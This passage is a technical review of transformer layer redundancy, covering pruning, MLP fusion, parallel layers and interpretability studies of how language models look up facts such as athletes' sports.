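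Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* for layers that are removed without a matrix replacing them. They varied both the calibration set-up used to judge the layers and the search algorithm. The set-up had a much larger effect on which layers looked removable, and different algorithms mostly chose similar sets when the set-up was the same. Redundancy therefore depends partly on the task used to measure it, so a list of redundant layers from one kind of text may not apply to another.

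Multiple-choice scores can also hide losses that appear when a model has to write out a solution. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* found that removing certain single layers sharply reduced scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on HumanEval+, a programming test. These layers differed between Qwen and Mistral and between the two tasks. A long solution has many steps, and an error in any of them can spoil the answer. The study removed the layers without fitting matrices to replace them, so it doesn't show how much of the loss a linear replacement would have prevented. Su and colleagues evaluated their fitted matrices only on text prediction and multiple-choice questions, so their results don't show this either.

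## Replacing several layers with one MLP

In the models that Su and colleagues tested, linear maps reversed only about half of the loss increase caused by removing layers. An MLP might reverse more of it because it is nonlinear. Researchers can train a new MLP to imitate the missing layers, or merge the model's existing MLPs.

### Training a network to imitate the layers

An early example of the first approach is LLM-Streamline, a compression method from *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models* (2024) by Chen, Hu and colleagues. It removes the run of consecutive layers that changes the direction of the hidden state least, the same rule *ReplaceMe* later used. It then trains a small network to replace those layers, using squared error as the loss. The researchers used 30,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text to train the network and 500 of them to choose the layers.

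They compared plain MLPs, SwiGLU MLPs and a full transformer layer as replacements. They also tried MLPs of half the usual width and several ways to initialize the transformer layer, such as copying the first removed layer. The choice made little difference on Llama 2 7B, where average accuracy on 12 classification tests ranged from 43.8% to 46.0%, with the half-width plain MLP scoring highest. The transformer layer did no better than the plain MLPs on these tests, even though its attention could have supplied missing context. It may have needed more training, because its loss was still falling after 20 passes over the data, while the MLPs had converged by the tenth.

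The table gives average scores for models with about a quarter of their parameters removed.

| Model and tests | Intact | Layers deleted | Plain MLP instead | Transformer layer instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 12 classification tests | 49.2 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 45.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, 3 generation tests | 32.0 | 19.5 | 22.4 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2 13B, 12 classification tests | 57.0 | 54.5 | 53.2 | 53.1 |
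| Llama 2 13B, 3 generation tests | 36.9 | 22.0 | 28.4 | 27.9 |

The comparison slightly understates how much the networks help, because the parameter counts imply that each network replaced nine of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers, while the version without a network skipped only eight.

Averaged over 11 of the 12 classification tests, the 13B model's accuracy is 54.6% when an MLP replaces the removed layers and 53.6% when the layers are simply deleted. Deletion has the higher average across all 12 tests only because of WSC, a pronoun test, where accuracy rose from 51.0% to 64.4% after deletion and fell to 37.5% with the MLP.

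Chen and colleagues suspected that such gains were lucky guesses. In one shortened Llama 2 7B, 305 answers on a reading test changed from right to wrong and 353 from wrong to right, so accuracy rose only slightly although 19% of the results had changed. They therefore proposed a second score, stability, which measures how often the shortened model is right or wrong on the same questions as the intact model. It gives more weight to questions on which the intact model distinguished more clearly between the options. The MLP raised stability from 73.2% to 83.7% in the 7B model and from 81.1% to 84.9% in the 13B model, so it kept both models closer to their original behaviour, even where average accuracy suggested otherwise.

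The paper reports that the models kept 93% of their performance on classification and 77% on generation. The generation figure uses the better network for each model, and the MLP alone kept 70% in Llama 2 7B. Performance fell much more in mathematics than the average suggests. On GSM8K, the MLP versions scored 2.2% (down from 16.5%) in the 7B model and 4.1% (down from 29.0%) in the 13B model. Better results on summaries and yes-or-no questions kept the averages up.

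Chen and colleagues did not test a linear map, so their results don't show how much the nonlinearity helped. Results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest that a matrix can recover much of the lost performance. Deleting layers from that model left 58% of the original classification score, and replacing them with a trained transformer layer raised this to 91%. Yun and colleagues used the same rule to remove a somewhat shorter run of layers from the model and tested it on other questions. Accuracy fell from 67.8% to 42.6%, and one fitted matrix raised it to 60.0%, or 89% of the original. A fair comparison would need the same layers and tests.

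*Thinking at the Right Size* (Zhou, Kangaslahti et al., 2026) later confirmed this weakness in generation by retesting LLM-Streamline on Qwen3-4B, with a transformer layer as the replacement. The shortened models recovered little of their ability to write out answers, especially at the smaller sizes.

### Merging MLPs that the model already has

The second approach needs no training. In *FFN Fusion* (2025), Bercovich, Dabbah and colleagues at NVIDIA merged successive MLPs into a single wider one. (FFN, short for feed-forward network, is another name for the MLP.) Their method applies to layers without attention.

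Let f(x) and g(x) be the updates that two such layers compute from a state x. Run one after the other, they give

x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))

If the first update is small, the second can be expanded around x:

g(x + f(x)) ≈ g(x) + g′(x)f(x)

where g′(x) is the Jacobian of g. If the last term is small enough to drop, the two layers together are close to

x + f(x) + g(x)

Both updates now depend only on x, so the model can compute them at the same time. The dropped term, g′(x)f(x), is how much the first layer's update changes the second's. It is the first-order part of the dependence δ that Kim and Lim measured.

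For example, if f(x) = 0.1x, g(x) = 0.1x² and x = 2, the first update is 0.2. The second is 0.1 × 2.2² = 0.484 in the original order and 0.1 × 2² = 0.4 in parallel.

| Version | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | 2.684 | 0 |
| Reverse order | 2.640 | 0.044 |
| Parallel | 2.600 | 0.084 |
| Both deleted | 2.000 | 0.684 |

The dropped term is g′(2)f(2) = 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, which is almost all of the parallel error. Deleting the layers gives an error about eight times as large. If both functions shrink tenfold, the deletion error falls about elevenfold, to 0.061, but the parallel error falls about a hundredfold, to 0.0008. This is because deletion loses both updates, while running the layers in parallel loses only roughly the product of the first update and the slope of the second. Layers with small updates can therefore be safe to run in parallel even when they are not safe to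 delete.

For a stack of n layers with updates f₁ to fₙ, the same expansion gives

x + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) + Σᵢ<ⱼ fⱼ′(x)fᵢ(x) + higher-order terms

The parallel version keeps only x and the first sum. The second sum has one term for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of layers, so a long stack can accumulate a large error even if every pair interacts weakly.

The next step, from parallel MLPs to a single MLP, is exact. In the SwiGLU form, each MLP computes D[Swish(Wx) ⊗ Zx]. Stack W₁ on top of W₂ to get W\*, stack Z₁ on top of Z₂ to get Z\*, and put D₁ and D₂ side by side. Then

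D₁[Swish(W₁x) ⊗ Z₁x] + D₂[Swish(W₂x) ⊗ Z₂x] = [D₁ D₂][Swish(W\*x) ⊗ Z\*x]

Swish and ⊗ work entry by entry, so the two sets of entries stay separate until the last matrix adds their contributions. Bercovich and colleagues prove this for any number of MLPs. The MLPs must all receive the same input, so the merged MLP uses a single normalisation step, taken from the last layer of the group.

The merged MLP has as many weights as the original MLPs combined. It makes the model faster because GPUs that share the work have to exchange results after every layer, and a few wide layers need fewer exchanges than many narrow ones.

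In *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025) averaged the weights of neighbouring layers in Llama 2 7B and found that this did almost the same damage as deleting layers. The entries inside an MLP have no fixed order, so averaging two MLPs mixes unrelated entries, while concatenating them keeps every entry.

### Fusing 49 MLPs into four

The main test of FFN Fusion used a model derived from Llama-3.1-405B. An earlier NVIDIA method, Puzzle, had searched for parts of Llama that it could shrink or remove with little loss in quality. The resulting model had 253 billion parameters and 126 layers, including 50 consecutive layers without attention.

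Bercovich and colleagues merged 49 of those 50 MLPs into four, in groups of 8, 12, 15 and 14. They used four groups because one MLP containing all 49 would not have fit in GPU memory, but splitting them also reduces the error. The four groups drop the first-order effects between 290 pairs of layers, compared with 1,176 for a single group, because each group still receives the output of the groups before it.

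Before further training, accuracy on MMLU fell from 84.23% to 82.76%, and the score on MT-Bench, which rates chat answers out of ten, fell from 8.83 to 8.35. Further training raised the scores to 85.17% and 9.10.

To find layers that they could merge, the researchers removed each layer i in turn and recorded how much the update of every other layer j changed direction:

Mᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(uⱼ, uⱼ without layer i)

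A value near zero means that layer j adds nearly the same thing with or without layer i. Two early layers affected almost every layer after them. The researchers chose to merge the 50 attention-free layers because their values were consistently low.

The measure is useful for finding candidates for replacement but can't predict the damage exactly. It doesn't capture changes in the length of an update, and it includes indirect effects, because removing layer i also changes the outputs of the layers between i and j. It is computed by removing one layer at a time, while a merged MLP cuts the links between many layers at once.

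In a smaller model, the damage grew with more merging. Puzzle had reduced Llama-3.1-70B to 49 billion parameters, with one run of 10 attention-free layers and another of 18. Bercovich and colleagues merged 26 of these 28 layers' MLPs in increasingly large groups, without further training.

| MLPs after merging | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 26 (not merged) | 80.73 | 8.87 |
| 12 | 80.64 | 8.72 |
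| 6 | 80.29 | 8.54 |
| 3 | 80.39 | 8.30 |
| 2 | 79.98 | 8.25 |

The MMLU score hardly changed, but the chat score fell at every step, so here too a multiple-choice test may not detect losses that appear in longer answers.

The researchers left the last MLP of each run out of the merge because including it did more damage. When they merged both runs, including the last MLP of the first run lowered the chat score from 8.25 to 7.64. But when they merged only the first run, leaving out its first MLP worked as well as leaving out its last (8.42 against 8.39). The extra damage from merging that last MLP therefore seems to depend on what else has changed in the model.

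### Needed, but not in sequence

These experiments distinguish necessary layers from sequential ones, which a deletion test cannot do. A layer is necessary if removing its update harms the model's predictions. Two layers are sequential if the later one needs the earlier one's update in its input. Only sequential layers require depth, because a wider model could compute the others in parallel.

In the 49-billion-parameter model, merging 26 MLPs into three lowered the combined MMLU and chat score by 3.5%. Deleting only the 15 least important MLPs lowered it by 5%, and deleting 20 by 8.7%. Many of these MLPs were therefore necessary, but they kept most of their value when they no longer received one another's output. For the larger model, Bercovich and colleagues write that deleting the 49 MLPs would severely damage performance, but they give no figure.

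Reversing the order of the MLPs tests the same idea without merging them. With two layers, reversal replaces the term g′(x)f(x) with f′(x)g(x). If both terms are small, the order should matter little. In four stretches of five to eight layers in the 49-billion-parameter model, reversing the MLPs gave combined scores of 83.3 to 84.1, almost the same as merging them (83.2 to 84.2) and close to the original 84.7. On its own, the reversal test would be weaker evidence, because the order would also matter little if the two terms were large but similar.

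Bercovich and colleagues explain the result by the size of the updates, which were smaller relative to the state in the merged layers than elsewhere. They point out that small updates would also seem to justify deleting the layers, but deletion does much more damage than merging. The number example shows why this can happen even when the updates are small.

A small update is not enough, however, because g′(x) may be large. *First Attentions Last* (2025) describes such a case in GPT-2. The inputs to the MLPs in neighbouring layers were very similar, yet cutting the link between an attention update and the MLP after it still harmed the model significantly, though less than removing whole layers. MLPs that process names in early layers can also be hard to merge.

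The 50 attention-free layers also differ from those of the original Llama, because Puzzle removed attention where this did little harm and adjusted the model through training. Both steps could have made the layers less dependent on each other, so the result doesn't show that 49 consecutive layers of Llama-3.1-405B were nearly independent before these changes.

### Running full layers in parallel

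Full layers are harder to run in parallel because attention adds more dependencies between them. Even within one layer, the MLP's input normally includes the attention update. *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* (2026) describes a test that measures how much each MLP's output changes when its input omits that update. The layers with the smallest changes could run attention and the MLP in parallel with much less loss of quality than the layers with the largest changes.

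Calvo González and colleagues ran whole layers in parallel in the original Llama 2 7B, so their results do not depend on earlier pruning. Every layer received the same input, and each layer's MLP also received that layer's attention update, but nothing from the other layers. Running ten consecutive layers this way, starting at layer 17, raised perplexity from 6.2 to 9.3. Randomly reordering ten layers, starting at layer 15, raised it to 9.1.

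Parallel pairs worked over a much longer stretch. The model ran layers 4 and 5 in parallel, then 6 and 7, and so on up to layer 29, which reduced 32 sequential steps to 19 and gave a perplexity of 9.1. Groups of three worked less well. In a pair, a layer misses the update of at most one neighbour, while the last layer in a group of ten misses nine updates.

Going from 6.2 to 9.1 is still a 47% increase, so the layers are only partly independent. This fits Kim and Lim's finding that one layer substantially changes the next layer's update.

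Calvo González and colleagues tested question answering with a faster version that adds both layers' attention updates together before either MLP runs. Llama 2 7B scored 45.8% on MMLU originally, 45.3% with 14 layers paired, and 35.2% with 18 paired. Accuracy on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage, fell only from 78.2% to 73.7% with 18 layers paired, so the number of sequential steps the model needs depends on the task.

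Bercovich and colleagues found a similar threshold in their 49-billion-parameter model. They ran groups of four full layers in parallel, starting with the group that had the weakest measured dependence. MMLU was 80.5% with one parallel group and 80.0% with two, but fell to 77.9% with three and 56.1% with four. Running 16 full layers in four parallel groups did far more damage than merging 26 attention-free MLPs into two.

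### What later training repairs

After fusion, the researchers trained the 253-billion-parameter model on about 65 billion more tokens by distillation, in which a model learns to match the outputs of a larger one. It then scored higher than the unfused model, which had scored 84.23% without this extra training. The training could have repaired the damage from fusion, but it could also have taught the model things that the unfused version lacked, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

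The score before training is better evidence of how the model used its layers, because it measures the original weights in a new arrangement. The score of 82.76% means that most of what the MLPs contributed to MMLU did not depend on running them all in sequence. The score after training shows that a model with fewer sequential steps can learn to perform as well. It doesn't show that the original layers were independent, because training can move a computation to other layers or change how the model does it.

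More training can recover some of the accuracy lost when a single layer replaces several. Chen and colleagues replaced a run of layers in Llama 2 7B with one transformer layer and trained only that layer to predict text. The model scored 2.1% on the GSM8K math benchmark after training on 30,000 samples and 10.6% after 5.49 million, compared with 16.5% for the intact model. The one layer had therefore learned to supply much of what the problems required. The improvement suggests that the collapse at 30,000 samples was partly due to too little training.

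Calvo González and colleagues trained the paired layers of Llama 3.2 3B, which raised the MMLU score from 84% to 94% of the original model's, but more training brought no further gain. They used only two text samples per step, so a larger training run might have raised it further.

Deleting layers leaves more to repair because it removes weights as well as sequential steps. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* describes a favourable test in which the shortened models were trained on GSM8K solutions written by the original models.

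| Model | Intact | After deleting layers | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |

Mistral-7B scored 11.3%, compared with 46.1% when intact. Even a Llama model that had lost half its layers and was then trained on about 94 billion tokens solved only 23.9% of the problems after further fine-tuning.

The training text also affects how well a model does mathematics after layers are removed. Zhou and colleagues removed about every second layer of Qwen3-4B and trained each remaining layer to produce the output of the group of layers it now stood in for. Training on ordinary text alone left the smaller models weak at writing out solutions. Training on the same number of tokens, one billion, but taking half of them from worked mathematics answers, gave much better results on both mathematics and other generation tasks. Classification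 scores were similar with either training text. If a model fails to recover after one kind of training, that is therefore weak evidence that the task needs the original number of layers.

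## How names and facts are processed across layers

To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model has to combine two common names, find a fact about that combination and use it at the end of the sentence. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) traced these steps in Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 32 layers. They found that a sum or a matrix can replace some stretches of the model, but the stretch between them needs several nonlinear MLPs.

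The Google DeepMind researchers started with several thousand athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. They kept the 1,500 for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%, so the intact model's accuracy is 100% by construction. Each prompt began with an example about a golfer, which made clear that the answer should be a sport.

### From a name to a sport

The researchers number the layers from 0 to 31 and follow the state of the name's last token, such as "Jordan". Many people share that surname, so the token alone rarely determines the sport. Attention in layers 0 and 1 adds information from the earlier parts of the name. Removing attention in either layer was catastrophic, but replacing all attention outputs from layer 2 on with their averages did little harm. The text before the name also mattered little.

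For names of two tokens, the first two layers do something close to addition. The researchers fixed the attention weights at their average values and replaced the output of layer 1's MLP with its average. The state entering layer 2 then becomes

h₂ = e_first(Michael) + e_last(Jordan) + c

where e_first and e_last are tables with one vector for each vocabulary token, and c is a constant. The tables use different directions, so "Duncan" as a first name stays distinct from "Duncan" as a surname. Layer 0's MLP fits into these tables because Pythia computes attention and the MLP in parallel. Its input is the token's own starting vector, so its output is the same wherever that token appears.

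The MLPs of layers 2 to 6 then transform this sum into a state that contains the athlete's sport in a linearly readable form. Later, an attention head in layer 16 copies the sport to the end of the prompt. When this head attends only to the name's last token, its output is a fixed matrix OV times that token's state. This gives a linear readout:

scores = W_sports · OV · (h₁₆ − h̄₁₆)

Here W_sports contains the rows of the unembedding matrix for the three sports, and h̄₁₆ is the average state. The matrices come from the model's weights, so the readout cannot overfit the way a trained classifier can. Replacing everything from layer 16 on with this readout lowered accuracy only from 100% to 98%. Some of the errors occur because the head attends to an earlier token of the name.

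| Version of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Intact | 100% |
| Linear readout in place of everything from layer 16 on | 98% |
| Linear readout, and no attention from layer 2 on | 94% |
| The same, reading the sport after layer 6 | 85% |
| The same, also without layer 1's MLP | 81% |

The linear readout chooses between three words, so it replaces half the model for only one question. The drop from 94% to 85% also shows that layers 7 to 15 contribute something. The researchers think the MLPs in these layers mostly strengthen a sport signal that is already present.

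### Why one matrix cannot look up the athlete

Since the state entering layer 2 is a sum, any linear score computed from it is also a sum, with one part for the first name and one for the surname. This means that

score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

If both real players get a high score for basketball, at least one of the swapped names must get a high score too, so a linear map can't recognise a combination of names without also recognising some wrong ones. Linear classifiers trained on the summed vectors identified the sport of about 50% of held-out athletes, where guessing would get 33%. They did better than guessing, probably because some names contain unusual tokens or are more common in one sport. The five MLPs reached 86% on two-token names.

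A single nonlinear step could in principle do the lookup. The neuron

ReLU(is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1)

outputs 1 when both names are present and 0 otherwise, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If the neurons in layers 2 to 6 all worked this way, each would read the name tokens directly, and the five MLPs could run in parallel as one wide MLP.

Google DeepMind researchers tested this by cutting the path between each pair of MLPs. They replaced the earlier MLP's contribution to the later one's input with its average, while the rest of the model still received the original contribution. Performance fell significantly, especially when they cut paths from layer 2's MLP. The effect was clearer in loss and KL divergence than in accuracy.

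This doesn't prove that the later MLPs build on a partial lookup. For example, layer 2's MLP might always double the surname's vector, and training might have adapted later MLPs to the doubled version. Cutting the path would then do damage even if every MLP detected combinations on its own.

A second experiment addresses this objection better. For any number computed in the model, one can measure how strongly it responds to the full name beyond its response to each part:

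excess = (Michael Jordan) − (other Jordans) − (other Michaels) + (all other names)

Each bracket is an average over names of that kind. The excess is 0 if the number is a first-name part plus a surname part, and 1 for the neuron above. The researchers measured how much of the excess in the sport readout came from activation functions in neurons that write directly to it. The median was about 23%, so most of the signal seems to come from combinations that earlier MLPs had computed. They warn that this experiment is complicated and involved many subjective choices.

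Together, the two results are fairly good evidence that Pythia looks up athletes in several dependent steps. But the researchers cut one path at a time, so we don't know how much accuracy would remain if all five MLPs were merged as in FFN Fusion.

The results also do not show that every model needs several steps. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu et al., 2026) gives an exact formula for the weights of a single MLP that stores a set of facts, with no training. This MLP stores facts at the best rate that information theory allows, and it works inside a transformer. One wide enough MLP could therefore hold a table of athletes and sports that training happened to spread over five layers in Pythia.

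### A test with four names

The researchers also measured directly how far the MLPs depart from adding up the parts of a name. They swapped two athletes' surnames and compared the average output for the real names with the average for the swapped names. If an MLP is linear, the two averages are equal.

Here is a version with single numbers instead of vectors. Let Michael be 1, Tim 4, Jordan 2 and Duncan 3.

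| Name | Sum of the parts | Linear: 2x | Nonlinear: ReLU(x − 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Tim Duncan | 7 | 14 | 2 |
| **Average of the real names** | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| Michael Duncan | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Tim Jordan | 6 | 12 | 1 |
| **Average of the swapped names** | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |

The average outputs for the real and swapped names differ by 0 under the linear function and by 0.5 under the nonlinear one. To judge whether 0.5 is large, we compare it with the distance for two unrelated names. Suppose their parts sum to 2 and 5. Their average output is 7 under the linear function, which is 3 away from the real names' average, and 0 under the nonlinear one, which is 1 away. The test score is the swapped names' distance from the real average divided by the unrelated names' distance, so it is 0/3 = 0 for the linear function and 0.5/1 = 0.5 for the nonlinear one. A score of 1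 would mean that the swapped names are no closer to the real ones than unrelated names are.

Most of Pythia's MLPs in layers 2 to 6 scored 0.6 to 0.7, though layer 2's scored somewhat lower. Shuffling the weights within the MLPs lowered the scores to between 0.2 and 0.4, so training has made these MLPs more nonlinear on names than their architecture alone would. The score for the full state, which also contains everything carried over from earlier layers, rose from about 0.3 after layer 2 to 0.5 after layer 6.

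These scores are ratios of distances, so squaring them gives a rough share of variance. If an MLP's output is the sum of a part that depends on the first name, a part that depends on the surname, and a part specific to the combination, and these parts are uncorrelated, then the squared score is the combination's share of the total variance. That share is about 36–49% for the MLPs, so the separate first-name and surname parts would still account for more than half of the variance in their output. For the full state after layer 6, the combination's share is about 25%.

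By this estimate, a matrix replacing layers 2 to 6 could reach an R² of about 0.75 on the full state but would be almost useless for finding the athlete's sport. A linear readout of the matrix's output is equivalent to a single linear readout of the summed names, and trained classifiers of that kind were right for only about 50% of held-out athletes.

Swapping surnames between two unknown names gave similar scores in the four-name test, so the test doesn't show that the nonlinearity stores facts. The MLPs appear to separate combinations of names in general. The researchers therefore considered a two-stage account, in which the first few MLPs give each full name a distinctive vector and later ones attach the sport to it. A strict version of this account is wrong, because the sport became gradually easier to read from layer to layer, with a larger improvement between layers 4 and 5. Part of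 that larger improvement comes from a single neuron in layer 5 that responds more to baseball players. Fixing this neuron at its average value raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284.

### Reading a fact with one matrix per relation

The linear readout in Pythia distinguishes between three sports. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) tests the same idea on 47 relations, such as a country's capital or an adjective's superlative, with a readout that can output any token in the vocabulary. Most of the paper's results are for GPT-J, which has 28 layers.

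Let s be the state of the subject's last token at a middle layer, for example the last token of "Miles Davis". Let F(s) be the final state at the end of the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", from which the model predicts "trumpet". For each relation they approximated F by

F(s) ≈ βWs + b

W = average of J(sᵢ)

b = average of F(sᵢ) − J(sᵢ)sᵢ

where J(sᵢ) is the Jacobian of F at subject i. They averaged over eight subjects and tested the map on others. It replaces all the remaining layers and also moves information from the subject to the end of the prompt, but only for prompts that express that relation.

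They call the map faithful for a subject if it gives the same top token as the model. They scored only subjects for which the model itself answered correctly. The table shows the range across different prompt wordings.

| Relation in GPT-J | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Adjective to superlative | 92–93% |
| Country to capital | 84–87% |
| Athlete to sport | 78–81% |
| Person to occupation | 41–46% |
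| Company to chief executive | below 6% |

Faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of the relations. It was lowest for relations whose answers are names of people or companies. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method the researchers tried reproduced more than 6% of those answers. The researchers suggest that there are too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly at one layer, so it may need several layers to retrieve them.

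A high score is also less impressive when a relation has few possible answers. With β = 0, the map returns the same vector for every subject, but it still matched the model in 17% of cases on average because some relations have few answers. At the best value, β = 2.25, it matched the model in 59% of cases on average.

If F were linear, the right value of β would be 1, but at that value faithfulness was only 43%. Hernandez and colleagues compared the average Jacobian with the actual change in F between pairs of subjects, and found that the true slope was about 2.5 times as steep for sports and 4.2 times as steep for capitals. They attribute the mismatch to layer normalisation. But an average Jacobian can also be flatter than the best-fitting line because the function is nonlinear, as in the earlier SiLU example, so the relations with high scores aren't necessarily linear.

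The map also depends on the layers before it. When Hernandez and colleagues applied it to the subject's starting vector instead of a middle-layer state, it worked much worse. For sports, it worked from layers 7 to 17 of GPT-J and then became much less faithful. This drop disappeared when the answer came directly after the name in the prompt. They suggest that late layers replace information about the subject with information needed for the next token, which helps the map only if the next token is the answer. As in Pythia, the linear stretch begins only after some nonlinear layers.

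They also tested whether the model uses the information the map extracts. To change the model's answer from "trumpet" to "guitar", they used an approximate inverse of W to compute the change in s that should produce the new answer, added it to s and ran the remaining layers. With the best layer for each relation, these edits worked in 81% of cases on average.

The fact can be present in the subject's state even when the model gives a false answer. In one experiment, prompts stated a false claim twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked the model to complete a third statement. GPT-J gave the true answer 2% of the time. The linear map, applied to the last mention of the subject, gave the true answer 54% of the time, so the model had evidently looked up the fact at the subject before repeating the false claim.

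### What the matrices extract

Later studies examined which relations are closest to linear and what the maps have in common. In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) tested the matrix with and without the added constant. On 14 relations between forms of a word, such as singular and plural, the matrix alone reproduced 90% of GPT-J's answers, and adding the constant raised this to 95%. On other relations, the matrix alone reproduced 40%, and adding the constant raised this to 61%.

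The constant matters more when a few answers are common. Xia and Kalita tested Llama-7b on the typical colours of things in several languages. The matrix alone was right 19% of the time, adding a constant to the unchanged state was right 45% of the time, and the full map was right 70% of the time. A constant can favour common colours, but it can't produce a different plural for each noun, so it made less difference for plurals, where the matrix alone scored 56% and the full map 68%.

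These tests check only the first token of the answer, so copying may partly explain the high scores for word forms. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) found that a map for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives. They think this is because a superlative often begins with the same token as its adjective. But Xia and Kalita found that their maps consistently ranked the correct form above the bare stem, so copying does not fully explain the scores.

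Christ and colleagues applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic were largely interchangeable, with a faithfulness of around 65% in any combination. Maps that give a country as the answer also worked on one another's subjects. The researchers conclude that a map extracts a broad property, such as gender or country, rather than a particular relation. This fits the failure on chief executives, who share no such property with the answers to other questions.

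Because the maps overlap so much, they can be stored together in far less space. The 47 matrices for GPT-J contain about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues trained a shared version with fewer than a million. It reproduced more of the answers than separately trained low-rank matrices did, but only the training examples were used in that comparison. On held-out examples from an extended set of 79 relations, the shared version scored 42%, compared with 30% for always giving the most common answer. The linear maps therefore improve on simple guessing by less than their scores suggest.

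### How many layers it takes to join split words

The first step in Pythia, combining the tokens of a name, is also necessary for ordinary words that the tokenizer splits. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, measured how many layers this takes. They artificially split English words that are normally one token in Llama 2 7B, then compared the state of the last piece at layer 30 of 32 with the state of the intact word. The cosine similarity was 0.91 for "poor" split into "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "error" split into "err" and "or".

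To find out which parts of the model join the pieces, they copied one component's output from a successful split into a failed one and measured how far the failed split's final state moved towards the successful word. When the two splits had the same last piece, as in this example, copying layer 1's attention output closed 53% of the gap. When the splits had the same first piece, as in "fo|lder" and "fo|od", copying the attention output closed only 1%, but copying layer 1's MLP output closed 53%. Attention thus brings in the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last one.

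Words split into more pieces need more layers, but the number grows slowly. Copying the whole state closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for words in two pieces and by layer 6 for words in six. Going from two pieces to three took about three more layers, and each further piece took less than one. The middle pieces pass information along, so several pieces can be joined partly in parallel.

Busigin and Pinter found the same division between attention and MLPs in twelve models. Models with rotary position encodings, which give attention direct access to the distance between tokens, needed 1 to 5 layers, while models that learn a separate vector for each position needed 5 to 10. This is probably because finding the previous token is easier when attention can use relative distance, but Busigin and Pinter haven't tested this explanation.

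Pythia fits this pattern because it has rotary encodings and its attention gathers the parts of a name within two layers. Names may still work differently from ordinary words. Busigin and Pinter had to exclude words that are always split, including many names, because there is no intact version to compare them with. Layer 1's MLP was also less important for athletes in Pythia, where removing it lowered accuracy by only four points. Most of the recognition of the combination happened in later MLPs.

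Joining split words may be another reason why some early layers are hard to remove. If the pieces aren't joined, every later layer works with the wrong meaning. For example, when "advanced" was split into "advance" and "d", Llama 2 predicted "raft" next, as if the "d" started a new word.

### Quick or gradual lookup

Pythia's lookup of athletes seems to be spread over many neurons. In a test with nine facts about Michael Jordan, the Google DeepMind researchers fixed each neuron in layers 2 to 6 at its average value and measured the effect on the model's recall of each fact. Different facts mostly depended on different neurons. If a single neuron had identified Jordan, fixing it at its average should have impaired recall of all nine facts.

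Some other models have neurons that come close to this. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons tied to 200 well-known people and places. For each entity, they used prompts that asked about different attributes and picked the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently at the end of the name. They searched all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B, and 99% of the neurons they picked were in layers 0 to 5. The same neuron usually responded to misspellings of the name and, in the cases they tested, to its acronym and to the name in other languages.

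Reversing and tripling the output of the neuron for Barack Obama reduced a measure of the model's recall of facts about him from 1.0 to 0.12, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Similar interventions worked selectively for 131 of the 200 entities. But reversing a neuron's output is a stronger intervention than removing it, because it adds a signal pointing away from the entity. The result therefore shows that changing the neuron's output can block recall, but doesn't show that recall normally depends on the neuron.

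Yona and colleagues also tried to produce recall with a single neuron. They replaced the name in a question with "X", gave that token the average state of many entities and then activated one entity's neuron. For questions that the model could already answer with the real name, the correct answer was among its five most likely tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron or none. They chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which probably raised the score somewhat. The evidence was weaker in the six other models they tested, and the method worked better for more popular entities.

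A neuron in layer 2 can select an entity without containing all the facts about it, because the remaining 25 layers may add them gradually. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in five newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. For each relation, they trained a low-rank linear map from the state of a name's last token to the vector the model uses to score the correct answer. They ranked all vocabulary tokens by how well each matched the map's output, then averaged 1 divided by the correct answer's rank, so a score of 1 means the correct answer always came first. For facts about people, the score was 0.44 at the first layer tested and 0.69 at the best layer. The best layer was usually 50–80% of the way through the model.

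This is much later than in Pythia, where the linear readout was about 90% accurate by layer 6 of 32. The Pythia test was easier, since choosing between three sports takes less information than picking one answer from the whole vocabulary. Ravfogel and colleagues' maps also had to produce vectors in the model's output coordinates, which may be easier from later states. Both findings make sense if models identify a familiar entity within the first few layers and keep adding facts about it, or making those facts easier to read, until well past the middle layer.

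Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that one layer can be enough to retrieve a single fact. In their construction, each subject's starting vector contains all its attributes added together, and a small MLP selects the requested one. One-layer transformers trained on random facts learned this structure. The researchers then gave the subjects new vectors encoding different facts, and the MLP retrieved many of these facts without further training.

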